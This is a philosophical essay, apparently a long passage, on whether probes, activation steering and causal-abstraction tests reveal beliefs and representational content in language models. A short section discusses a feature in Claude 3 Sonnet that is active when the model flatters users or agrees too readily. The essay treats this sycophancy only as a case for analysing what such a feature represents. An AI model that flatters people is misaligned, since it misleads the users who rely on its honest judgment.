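Azaria and Mitchell devised the first method. They collected thousands of statements with known truth values, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and trained probes to predict the truth values from a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probes were right 69 to 97 per cent of the time on subjects left out of the training. But hardly any of the statements contained the word "not", so Levinstein and Herrmann added some that did. The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

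| Subject of the statements | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Guessing would have given about 50 per cent. A probe that scored 82 per cent on plain statements about science but ignored "not" altogether would have scored 18 per cent on their negations. These probes did somewhat better than that, but they had evidently learned something that correlates with truth only in simple sentences.

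The second method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no truth values. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe to make the following quantity small, where p is the probe's output:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two outputs sum to 1, as credences in a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes made the quantity very small but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. They gave the plain statements an average of at least 0.97 and the negated ones less than 0.04, although about half of each were true. Outputs of 0.97 and 0.03 sum to 1 whichever statement is true, so the training did not penalise the probes for detecting negation instead of truth.

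More negations in the training data might fix this fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann had a more general worry. Anyone who trains a probe on labelled statements has to choose statements whose truth or falsity is beyond dispute. Nearly all the true ones will then also be commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to scientists, and a probe for any of these properties will score well. Testing for coherence doesn't rule out such probes, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not both also sum to 1.

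They added an analogy to explain why even an accurate probe might not reveal beliefs. A man has an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. When the uncle predicts that a share will rise, the nephew predicts that it will fall, and he is always right. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on his uncle's predictions, but they aren't his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own beliefs. A probe is like the nephew because its training rewards it for turning a model's activations into accurate numbers, whether or not the model uses those activations that way.

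### What more should a representation have to do?

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Probes test the first condition, and steering tests the second.

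Grammatical number is an easy case. After the word "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If a researcher edits the activations for "People" from plural to singular, the model should come to favour "is", which is the wrong verb, because the activations now stand for a singular where the text has a plural. Harding wanted the third condition because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman objects that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so the condition doesn't help to decide whether a state represents. The edit can still be useful if Yetman is right, because it links a particular error in the output to a particular change in the activations.

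Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adapted these ideas to belief. They proposed four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* Decoding the state gives mostly true results on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence.* The results are consistent across negations, conjunctions and rephrasings of the same claim.
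- *Uniformity.* One method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants.
- *Use.* The model tends to rely on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it determines its output.

Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone, Burns and colleagues relied on a form of coherence alone, and both teams found directions for something else. Uniformity was already in some doubt, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a practical requirement, since a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that nobody knew how to read.

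Marks and Tegmark's experiments also illustrate the test for use. They prompted a model to classify statements as true or false, and altered its activations along the supposed truth direction. If the model normally labels "Paris is in France" true but labels it false after the change, and the same happens across many statements, that is evidence that the model was using the direction to answer.

A researcher can't say whether a model's output changes "in the way appropriate to a belief" without assuming something about the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but would use them very differently. Chisholm and Geach raised the same problem for behaviourists. For grammar the assumption is harmless, because almost any model of English will try to make its verbs agree with their subjects.

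Steering also doesn't exclude all the rival properties. Suppose the direction tracks what people commonly believe. Moving the activations for "Paris is in France" along it would still make the model call the statement false, if the model bases its answers on common opinion. A better test would use a popular myth, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If the myth's activations fall on the "true" side, the model may believe the myth, or the direction may track common opinion. To tell which, a researcher would need to use myths that other evidence shows the model rejects.

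Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. They probed the residual stream and individual *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on diverse data gave consistent directions across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Results were particularly encouraging for the attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the findings support ascribing propositional attitudes to the models on some accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. That seems fair, and the findings answer the worry that probes detect something the models never use. But one can accept functionalism about belief, as Fodor did, and still deny that a state's role fixes what is believed.

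### Steering as a change of belief

Some researchers go further and describe steering as changing what a model believes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared steering with giving a model examples in its prompt. They used five personas, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general lean towards "Yes" couldn't explain the results.

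They changed two things. One was the number N of earlier questions in the prompt that already had answers in character, up to 128. The other was the strength m of a steering vector, which they obtained by averaging the model's activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. If P is the probability of an answer in character, their formula is

ln [P / (1 − P)] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

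The values of a, b, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's average behaviour. In Bayesian terms, b reflects the model's initial probability for the persona, the last term is the evidence from the examples, and steering adds a constant to the starting point. If P starts at 10 per cent, adding 2.2 to the right-hand side raises it to 50 per cent, and adding another 2.2 raises it to 90 per cent. So near the middle of this range, a little more steering or a few more examples can change P sharply. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

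The fit is impressive, and it shows that steering and examples can substitute for each other in a regular way. It is weaker evidence that they change a belief. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of an answer in character is the model's degree of belief in the persona, so the experiment could not have shown that the two differ. The formula could equally describe a change in how much the model favours answering in character. Karl's choices between betting slips depended only on his credence multiplied by the value of the prize, so changing either could have had the same effect. Likewise, if a model's odds of giving an answer depend on such a product, an increase in either factor could add a constant to the log-odds.

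Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measured which of two competing answers was dominant inside a model while it reasoned. For example, they might falsely tell a model that George Auriol worked in London, when it otherwise answers "Paris", and then ask where he worked. They copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate prompt that asks the model to describe something, and checked whether the description mentioned Paris or London. Their score is the share of activations that yield the model's original answer minus the share that yield the false one. For Gemma-3-27B, the median score was 0.45 for a plain question, 0.34 when the original prompt mentioned the false answer in passing, and −0.35 when it asserted that answer.

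For the steering test, they found activations that yielded the answer the model had not chosen, and added them repeatedly during its reasoning, stopping just before the final answer. This raised the logit of that answer relative to the chosen one in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, where chance would be 50 per cent. Cases counted even if the final answer stayed the same, so these percentages don't show how often steering changed it.

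Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call what they measured "beliefs", which they define as representations of concepts that emerge in response to an input. In ordinary usage, though, someone can believe or doubt that Auriol worked in London, or be reminded of the city by an accent, but can't believe *London*. The contrast between mentioning London and asserting that he worked there suggests that the score reflects more than the presence of the word. But the steering test adds activations chosen because they yield "London" and finds that "London" becomes more likely. The result would probably have been much the same if the activations represented only the city.

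They also tested whether models can report on such states. They gave a model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 for how dominant a particular answer had been inside it, and asked it to label new questions without explaining what the labels meant. Accuracy ranged from 34 to 54 per cent, against 33 per cent for guessing. On factual questions, the researchers then added activations for the wrong answer to Gemma without changing the text. The share of questions for which Gemma reported high dominance for that answer rose from 17 to 47 per cent. A similar intervention on Llama made no difference in the other task, which asked what a pronoun referred to.

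In 2025 Jack Lindsey used a related technique, injecting activations for a concept and testing whether a model could report that concept. Such a report needs careful interpretation because activations for *bread* may simply make the word "bread" more likely, whether or not the model has noticed anything about itself. The evidence would be stronger if the model reported something odd before naming the concept, and rarely did so without an injection. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues regard this sort of research as limited by unclear features and inconclusive causal evidence. Their own numerical labels avoid the problem of making the reported word more likely, since nothing about London makes the number 3 more likely.

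### Flattery without the concept of flattery

Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters the user or agrees too readily. It is labeled "sycophancy", just as the bridge feature is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", but Chalmers warns that the two features may be quite different. A system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even without having that concept. Sycophancy looks more like a disposition or character trait. If it is one, the feature may help make the model flatter people without being about flattery.

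A state can cause a kind of behaviour without representing it, just as alcohol quite reliably makes people talkative without representing talkativeness. This matters when we infer a state's content from its effects, because an "X-related" change in output could be either talking *about* X or doing X. The bridge example didn't have this ambiguity, because a language model can only talk about a bridge.

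Chalmers allows that the model might have an explicit goal of being sycophantic, and so a state that represents sycophancy. A researcher could look for signs of this by checking whether the feature becomes active when the model reads a novel in which a courtier flatters a king, and whether suppressing the feature changes how well the model recognises the courtier's flattery. If the feature responds to other people's flattery and helps the model reason about it, the case that it represents the concept of sycophancy is much stronger. If it is active only when the model itself flatters, a disposition to flatter is the simpler explanation.

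The same doubt applies to the personas. A vector that makes Llama answer like a narcissist might do only that, without representing narcissism or making the model believe anything about narcissists. Chalmers also suggests that a feature might encode the model's uncertainty. Amplifying it might make the model hedge on every topic, but the feature would then change the model's attitude to many contents rather than supply a content of its own.

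### When steering does too much or nothing at all

Interventions seldom change only what the experimenter wants to change. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Probes predicted these ratings from activations recorded while the model was reading only the story, before any question about emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering the model towards sadness raised its ratings for sadness, but also raised those for anger and lowered those for happiness.

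The direction might represent sadness or something broader, such as unpleasantness. The researchers mapped the emotions using the model's ratings, and the distance between two emotions on the map helped predict how much steering for one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.65. The map also closely matched one based on people's ratings of emotion words. This suggests that the side effects aren't just noise, but it doesn't settle how to describe the direction. A person convinced that a story was sad might also expect more anger in it, because losses and injustices often occur together in stories. The extra anger could be an inference from sadness, or it could show that "sadness" was too narrow a label.

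Activations also behave differently when an intervention pushes them too far. Adding a large vector can produce combinations of values that never occur when the network runs normally. In the persona experiments, the neat relationship between steering and behaviour held only up to a strength of 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that stronger steering moves the activations outside the region where their formula applies. A state's effects there may be poor evidence of its content. A historical theory like Millikan's even provides a principled reason to ignore those effects, since they never helped the state survive training. Patching is somewhat safer, because each activation it inserts has occurred in a real run, but it can also create combinations that wouldn't occur naturally.

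Failure to steer is poor evidence that a state lacks a certain content, because the result can depend on which layers are steered and how the vector is made. The vectors for personas typically worked in only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. In the experiments on stories, steering one layer along a probe's direction failed because later layers undid the change. Steering seven layers at once worked, as did steering a single layer with a vector computed as the difference between two averages. A researcher who had tried only the probe's direction in one layer might have concluded that the direction played no part in the ratings.

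*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) examined how 12 language models represent their own beliefs and those of other people. The representations had a clear structure but were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and a steering vector could correct some of the models' wrong answers about what someone believed. A representation that seems absent with one prompt may therefore be present but too weak to affect the answer.

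Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, conclude that looking inside models for beliefs and desires is too fragile to deliver what researchers need, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. They are right that an internal direction labelled "belief" means little until someone has shown what it does. But steering experiments already measure behaviour. Unlike ordinary behavioural tests, they also show which internal state a given behaviour depends on. If two states were active when a model repeated a myth, a researcher could suppress each in turn and see which one the answer depended on.

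### A belief that was only a colour

A researcher who finds the right state has found a vehicle, and usually names it by describing its effect. A different experiment may show that the description was wrong. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* gives an example. Suppose a character in a story thinks that a box is blue when it is red. A researcher finds a small part of the activations that controls the model's answer when it is asked what the character thinks. Copying this part from a run about another story changes the answer to match that story. The obvious label for this part would be "the character's belief about the colour".

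But the same part also controls what the model says about reality. In three models, copying activations from a part identified using questions about belief moved answers about reality 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the copied value, compared with a baseline of 3 per cent. The part seems to hold a value, such as *blue*, without indicating whether it is what someone thinks or how things are. Other activations determine which of the two the model's answer will concern. The first experiment had identified a real vehicle, and the effect on answers about the character was real. The mistake would have been to infer that the state's content was about the character's belief because the affected answers were.

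More interventions can correct a label in this way, which is a considerable advantage over just observing a model's outputs. But they can't guarantee that no other label fits, and even a complete set of interventions may be compatible with more than one account of the algorithm. For instance, a value labelled *blue* might represent a colour or an English word. A researcher could copy the value from a French story into an English one and see whether the model output "blue" or "bleu". If it output "blue", the value would not be tied to a word of either language, but calling it a colour would still be the researcher's interpretation.

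## Can the same effects fit several contents?

Suppose a researcher could run every possible intervention on a network and record the results. To work out from this record what the network's states represent, she would usually describe the network as carrying out some algorithm and take each state to represent one of the algorithm's intermediate results. But several different algorithms often fit the same record, in which case it doesn't settle even which intermediate results the network computes.

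Researchers define fit precisely using *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables so that changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

### Swapping intermediate results

An *alignment map* rewrites the activations in a layer so that each variable of the algorithm gets its own block of numbers. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*. She replaces one variable's block in the base run with the block from the source run, then lets the network finish. She also runs the algorithm on the base input, with that variable set to the value it would have had on the source input. *Interchange-intervention accuracy*,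 or IIA, is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Activation patching is the special case in which she swaps the activations without rewriting them.

In symbols, let h(x) be the activations in a layer when the input is x, and let φ be the alignment map, which must be invertible. Write φ(h(x)) = (z₁(x), z₂(x), r(x)), where z₁ and z₂ are the blocks for two variables and r is whatever is left over. Swapping the first variable from source s into base b produces the activations

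h* = φ⁻¹(z₁(s), z₂(b), r(b)),

and the network continues from h*. If N*(b, s) is its answer and A*(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, then over n tests

IIA = (number of tests in which N*(b, s) = A*(b, s)) / n.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* requires, for causal abstraction in general, that τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every permitted change i. Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates complete states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm.

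*Distributed alignment search* uses training to look for the map that makes the answers agree most often, so researchers don't have to guess it. The map is usually a rotation. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) rotates the residual stream, swaps a few of the resulting dimensions and rotates the result back.

### Two algorithms that pass every test

Consider a network that receives four digits, each 0 or 1, and answers whether the number of 1s is even. Two algorithms for this task compare the digits in pairs:

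- Algorithm A works out P, whether digits 1 and 2 differ, and Q, whether digits 3 and 4 differ. It answers "even" if P and Q are the same.
- Algorithm B works out R, whether digits 1 and 3 differ, and S, whether digits 2 and 4 differ. It answers "even" if R and S are the same.

Both are correct, because a pair of digits contains an odd number of 1s exactly when the digits differ. Algorithm A is essentially a circuit from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

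The network has a layer of three units. U is active when digits 1 and 2 differ, V when digits 1 and 3 differ, and W when digits 1 and 4 differ. The network answers "even" when an even number of these units are active. Here are two inputs, with 1 for "active" or "differ":

| Input | U | V | W | P | Q | R | S | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | even |
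| Source: 1010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | even |

To test Algorithm A, let U stand for P, and let V and W together stand for Q. Q is 1 when exactly one of V and W is active. Swapping P from the source into the base makes P = 1 and Q = 0, so the algorithm answers "odd". In the network, U becomes 1 while V and W stay at 1, so three units are active and the network also answers "odd".

To test Algorithm B, let V stand for R, and let U and W together stand for S. Replacing R with its value from the source gives R = 0 and S = 1, so the algorithm outputs "odd". The matching swap in the network sets V to 0 and leaves only W active, so the network also outputs "odd".

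The same thing happens for every base and source. The number of active units is even exactly when U matches the value of Q that V and W encode, and also exactly when V matches the value of S that U and W encode. So both algorithms have an IIA of 1, without any rotation or other rewriting of the activations. A third algorithm, which pairs digit 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, passes every test too.

Unlike *triangle* and *trilateral*, P and R aren't coextensive, since they take different values on half of the 16 inputs. But the two algorithms don't quite contradict each other, because each is a coarser description of the three comparisons the network makes. No test supports the claim that the network *really* compares the first two digits and then the last two.

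Changing any one of U, V or W always reverses the network's answer. The three units therefore have the same output-side role, although each responds to a different comparison. The interchange tests can distinguish them only because the swapped values come from runs on known inputs.

### Any algorithm for the task

Algorithms A and B at least resemble what the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no limits on the alignment map, an algorithm needn't resemble the network's workings at all. Their theorem says that a network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm, given five assumptions:

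1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could put them all in a numbered list, even if the list never ended. Strings of text meet this condition.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it and clearly favours it over the others.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
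5. The network solves the task.

"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that gives the right answers on the same task. The theorem also covers only interventions that insert values arising from actual inputs, possibly after earlier swaps.

The proof constructs a map that already contains the answers. Since the inputs are countable, only countably many patterns of activation ever occur in a layer. The space of possible patterns is uncountable, so nearly all of it is unused. Different inputs produce different patterns, so each pattern identifies its input. The map can therefore rewrite a pattern as a list of numbers in which each number alone identifies the input. It assigns one number to each variable of the algorithm and leaves at least one spare.

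Swapping a variable then produces a list with mismatched serial numbers, which never occurs in an ordinary run. The swapped number identifies the source and the spare number identifies the base, so together they determine what the algorithm would answer. When the map turns the list back into activations, it can send the list to any unused pattern that makes the network give this answer. One is always available, because slightly changing a pattern that clearly favours an answer doesn't change the answer, so uncountably many patterns give it. The network therefore gives the required answer, but whoever built the map had to work out that answer beforehand.

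The assumptions exclude some networks. The parity network violates the second assumption because 1100 and 0011 produce the same activations in U, V and W. No map could recover the first digit from those units, so they cannot be aligned with an algorithm that stores the first digit at that stage. Language models seem less likely to lose information in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer, the standard kind of language model, almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct if numbers are not rounded.

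Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made similar arguments about computation in general. They argued that on a naive theory of what it takes to run a program, nearly anything runs nearly any program. David Chalmers replied that to run a program, a system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program, including what would happen if the parts were in other states. The theorem is a stronger version of their argument because its alignments satisfy requirements like Chalmers's.

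### Perfect scores for untrained models

A map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. In one task, a model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, have found a mango, and then the beginning of a sentence in which Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then picks the other person.

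The tests used Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million weights. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA reached 100 per cent even for randomly initialised models, which are untrained and can't do the task. Without a swap, the map and its inverse would cancel out, and the model would give its own poor answer. But the tests counted only runs in which the map had helped to rewrite the activations.

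The untrained models don't solve the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, and the theorem doesn't explain their perfect scores. The experiment raises the separate worry that a flexible map with enough training can learn to do the task for the network.

A second experiment tested small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. IIA fell sharply in the last of three layers with rotations but did not fall with non-linear maps, so the fall might not mean that the relevant comparisons were gone. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent even for an untrained network.

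Not every alignment was easy to find, however. For an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 examples, a non-linear map scored over 99 per cent on those examples, which suggests it had memorised them. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a program can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

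### Many explanations of one small network

The problem also arises without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are different ways to compute this, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", and they have different intermediate results.

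They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and then for logical operations that fitted the units in each circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with about 536 interpretations each on average. In the second, they started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms achieved an IIA of 1, and there were 159 perfect ways of placing them.

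These numbers are too high as a measure of how much the explanations differ about content, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different part of the network as an incompatible explanation. But the network did match more than one algorithm perfectly. And as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations that the first strategy found rose from 38 to 910,000.

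Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. This supports the idea that a state with more varied uses has more definite content, although more than one explanation remained.

Newer work finds similar ambiguity in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different components but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, but less common when it was high. Two circuits with the same function may be different vehicles for the same content, so these results are weaker evidence of indeterminate content than the two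 algorithms for "exclusive or".

Even when the algorithm is known, its variables may have no unique location in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can connect the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable.

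An engineer can reasonably accept several explanations of a network if all of them predict its behaviour and help to control it. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. But if two explanations assign different intermediate results to the same units, someone who wants to know what those units represent still has to choose between them or accept that there is no fact of the matter.

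### Which maps should count?

Most researchers avoid the theorem's strange alignments by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction is well motivated whatever answer one wants, because a layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives and so can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. A linear map therefore extracts roughly the information that the state's consumers could extract, while a map that does much more may perform computations that the consumers would otherwise have to perform.

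Sutter and colleagues' own results give this some support. As the largest Pythia model learned the task with the two names, a linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy, whereas a sufficiently flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. But they admit they can't turn this into a formal argument for linearity. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

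Some networks also store information in a way that linear maps miss. Researchers trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that a vector's direction stored the symbol while its size stored the symbol's position. A rule that allowed only linear maps would wrongly imply that such a network had no separate representation of position. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of this sort in a large pre-trained language model. So it is reasonable to assume that representations in language models are linear, but representations don't have to be linear.

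Requiring the map to be linear doesn't guarantee a unique algorithm either. Algorithms A and B both pass without any rewriting. A stricter test could also require that a weighted sum and a threshold be enough to read off each variable. This would exclude A and B, because no weighted sum of V and W can detect that exactly one of them is active, but it would still allow the description with three comparisons. The usual test doesn't enforce this requirement, because it restricts only the map and checks only the network's answers.

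Another proposal is to prefer the simplest explanation, or to penalise complicated maps. This also has some independent support, since there is evidence that people and neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. If so, training is more likely to have produced a simple algorithm. However, it is hard to say how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and researchers argued for years about how complex a probe should be without agreeing. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different account of a network. In the parity example, A and B are equally simple, because swapping the labels of digits 2 and 3 turns one into the other.

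The most promising restriction requires a map to work on inputs other than those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues repeated the two-name task, training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. They could no longer align the algorithm with an untrained Pythia model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one did fairly well. The untrained model's earlier score had apparently depended on testing the map with names used to train it.

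Scientists already reject theories that fit only the data used to construct them, so this restriction isn't specially designed to rescue theories of content. It also raises the question of which new inputs matter. A map might work for new names but fail for a sentence in the passive or in French. The parity network has no new inputs to try, because A and B both pass on all 16 inputs.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining with it

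*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and keeps a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm. A researcher can use even a strange alignment, at least in principle, to work out how to change the network so that it produces the effects the algorithm predicts. But an algorithm that a network implements in this sense may do little to explain the network's success.

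The paper illustrates this with a second circuit for the comparison of pairs. One of its variables, D₁, records whether the first two items match. The other, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies it. No variable records whether the last two items match, but one can recover this by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, and so translate the circuit into one that compares each pair separately. Under this translation, changing the comparison of the first pair means fixing D₁ and at the same time rewiring D₂ so that it depends only on the last two items. The vehicle of the content "the first two items match" would then be an operation on the circuit rather than any state the circuit is ever in.

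Few people would say that the second circuit solves the problem by making two separate comparisons. The paper attributes this reluctance to what we expect from a good explanation. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression, and can compare the two results. If she makes separate comparisons, she should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell the arrows apart. We would expect to predict this success from the algorithm only if she carries out the algorithm in a way that also works for new kinds of item. Similarly, researchers who located the variables a language model uses to check whether a price lies between two numbers could better predict how it would handle prices in an unfamiliar currency.

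This gives content a useful role in explanation, but the paper also concludes that the right restrictions may vary with the system, the task and what the researcher wants to explain. Someone who thinks that a state's content is a fact about the network will worry that it now depends on the researcher's interests. The best answer is that researchers choose which predictions to make, but not whether those predictions succeed. If only one algorithm correctly predicted a network's behaviour on a wide range of new inputs and after further training, its success would be a fact about the network.

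### What identifies the dimensions of a state space?

Philosophers argued about a similar problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content depends on its position in the network's *state space*, which has one dimension for each hidden unit's activation. On his view, states with similar contents are close together. In *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore asked what identifies the dimensions. If the first unit tracks sweetness in one network and price in another, two states with the same coordinates needn't have the same content. Comparing the two spaces seems to require knowing what each dimension represents, which is the sort of fact the theory was supposed to explain.

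They also objected that people with different histories would hardly ever share a position in the space. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (Calvo Garzón, 2003) discusses this difficulty, which resembles Fodor's objection to holism.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 with a method that compares distances instead of coordinates. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured how far apart the activations were for each pair of inputs, and checked whether pairs that were far apart in one network were also far apart in the other. The method works for networks with different numbers of units and doesn't require anyone to label the dimensions. Networks trained on the same categorisation task had similar arrangements of states, even when they had different numbers of hidden units or their inputs were encoded differently. Townsend (2023) extended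 the method to test theories on which a state represents something by sharing that thing's structure.

The method answers well the complaint that one can't compare state spaces without first interpreting their dimensions, but it doesn't show that distances fix content. In the parity network, the eight possible states of U, V and W form the corners of a cube. A cube has the same shape whichever of its three directions we call U, so the distances don't determine which direction concerns digits 1 and 2. Laakso and Cottrell could match states across networks because they knew which input had produced each one.

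Similar distances don't guarantee similar processing either. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing systems by these distances, as neuroscientists also do with brains, can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For example, if the round objects in a set of pictures are also the red ones, a network that responds to shape and one that responds to colour may arrange the pictures in much the same way.

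### What would the variables refer to?

The theorem concerns which algorithm a network implements. It shows that, when there is no limit on the map, perfect agreement under interchange interventions is no evidence for one algorithm over another that solves the same task. It doesn't show that a state represents everything that some map could extract from it. But it is a problem for constitutive theories on which a state's content is its place in whatever algorithm the network implements, because they will assign a state many contents at once unless they restrict the maps.

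Even the right restriction would leave part of a state's content open. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* explicitly assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and addresses only how the states in between acquire theirs. Suppose further evidence ruled out every algorithm except A, so we knew that some state recorded whether the first two digits differed. In one machine, a camera might supply those digits by coding a smile as 1 and a frown as 0. In another, the same network might receive 1 for an arrow pointing up and 0 for one pointing down. Every interchange test would give the same result in both machines, but the state would presumably concern faces in one and arrows in the other.

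## Do a state's causes settle what its effects leave open?

The two machines differ only in where their digits come from, which suggests looking at a state's causes when its effects don't settle its content. Fodor thought a theory of content could rely on causes alone if it picked out the right ones and so avoided the disjunction problem.

### Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence

Suppose a farmer has a mental symbol, COW, which cows usually cause. On a dark night, a horse causes it too. Fodor's idea was that horses can cause COW only because cows can, while cows could cause it without any help from horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory as three conditions, which together suffice for COW to mean *cow*:

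1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. If anything other than a cow causes COW, its power to do so depends on cows' power to do so, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

We can apply the second condition by imagining each connection broken in turn. If cows no longer caused COW, a horse that looked like a cow in the dark wouldn't cause it either. But if the farmer bought a good torch and stopped confusing the two animals, horses would no longer cause COW and cows still would. The horse connection depends on the cow connection but not the reverse, so COW means *cow* and the farmer has made a mistake about the horse. The theory also handles a thought about platypuses that leads to a thought about cows, since that first thought can cause COW only if cows can.

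The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but Fodor didn't want to conclude that salivation means *food*.

Boghossian restates the second condition in terms of possible worlds. There must be some worlds where horses cause COW and cows don't, because the symbol could have meant *horse*. The theory therefore requires only that some world where cows alone cause COW be closer to the actual world than any world where other things cause it and cows don't.

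### Causes that the theory ranks wrongly

These conditions don't include what COW leads the farmer to think or do, so the theory is a good test of how far causes alone can settle content. But the theory has trouble with several kinds of cause.

An electrode in the right place would make the farmer's neurons produce COW whether or not cows could. The electrode's ability to cause COW doesn't depend on cows' ability to cause it, so the second condition fails. The problem is worse for neural networks because a researcher can switch on any state directly by steering. Fodor could exclude such interventions, but he would need a reason that didn't assume what the state represents.

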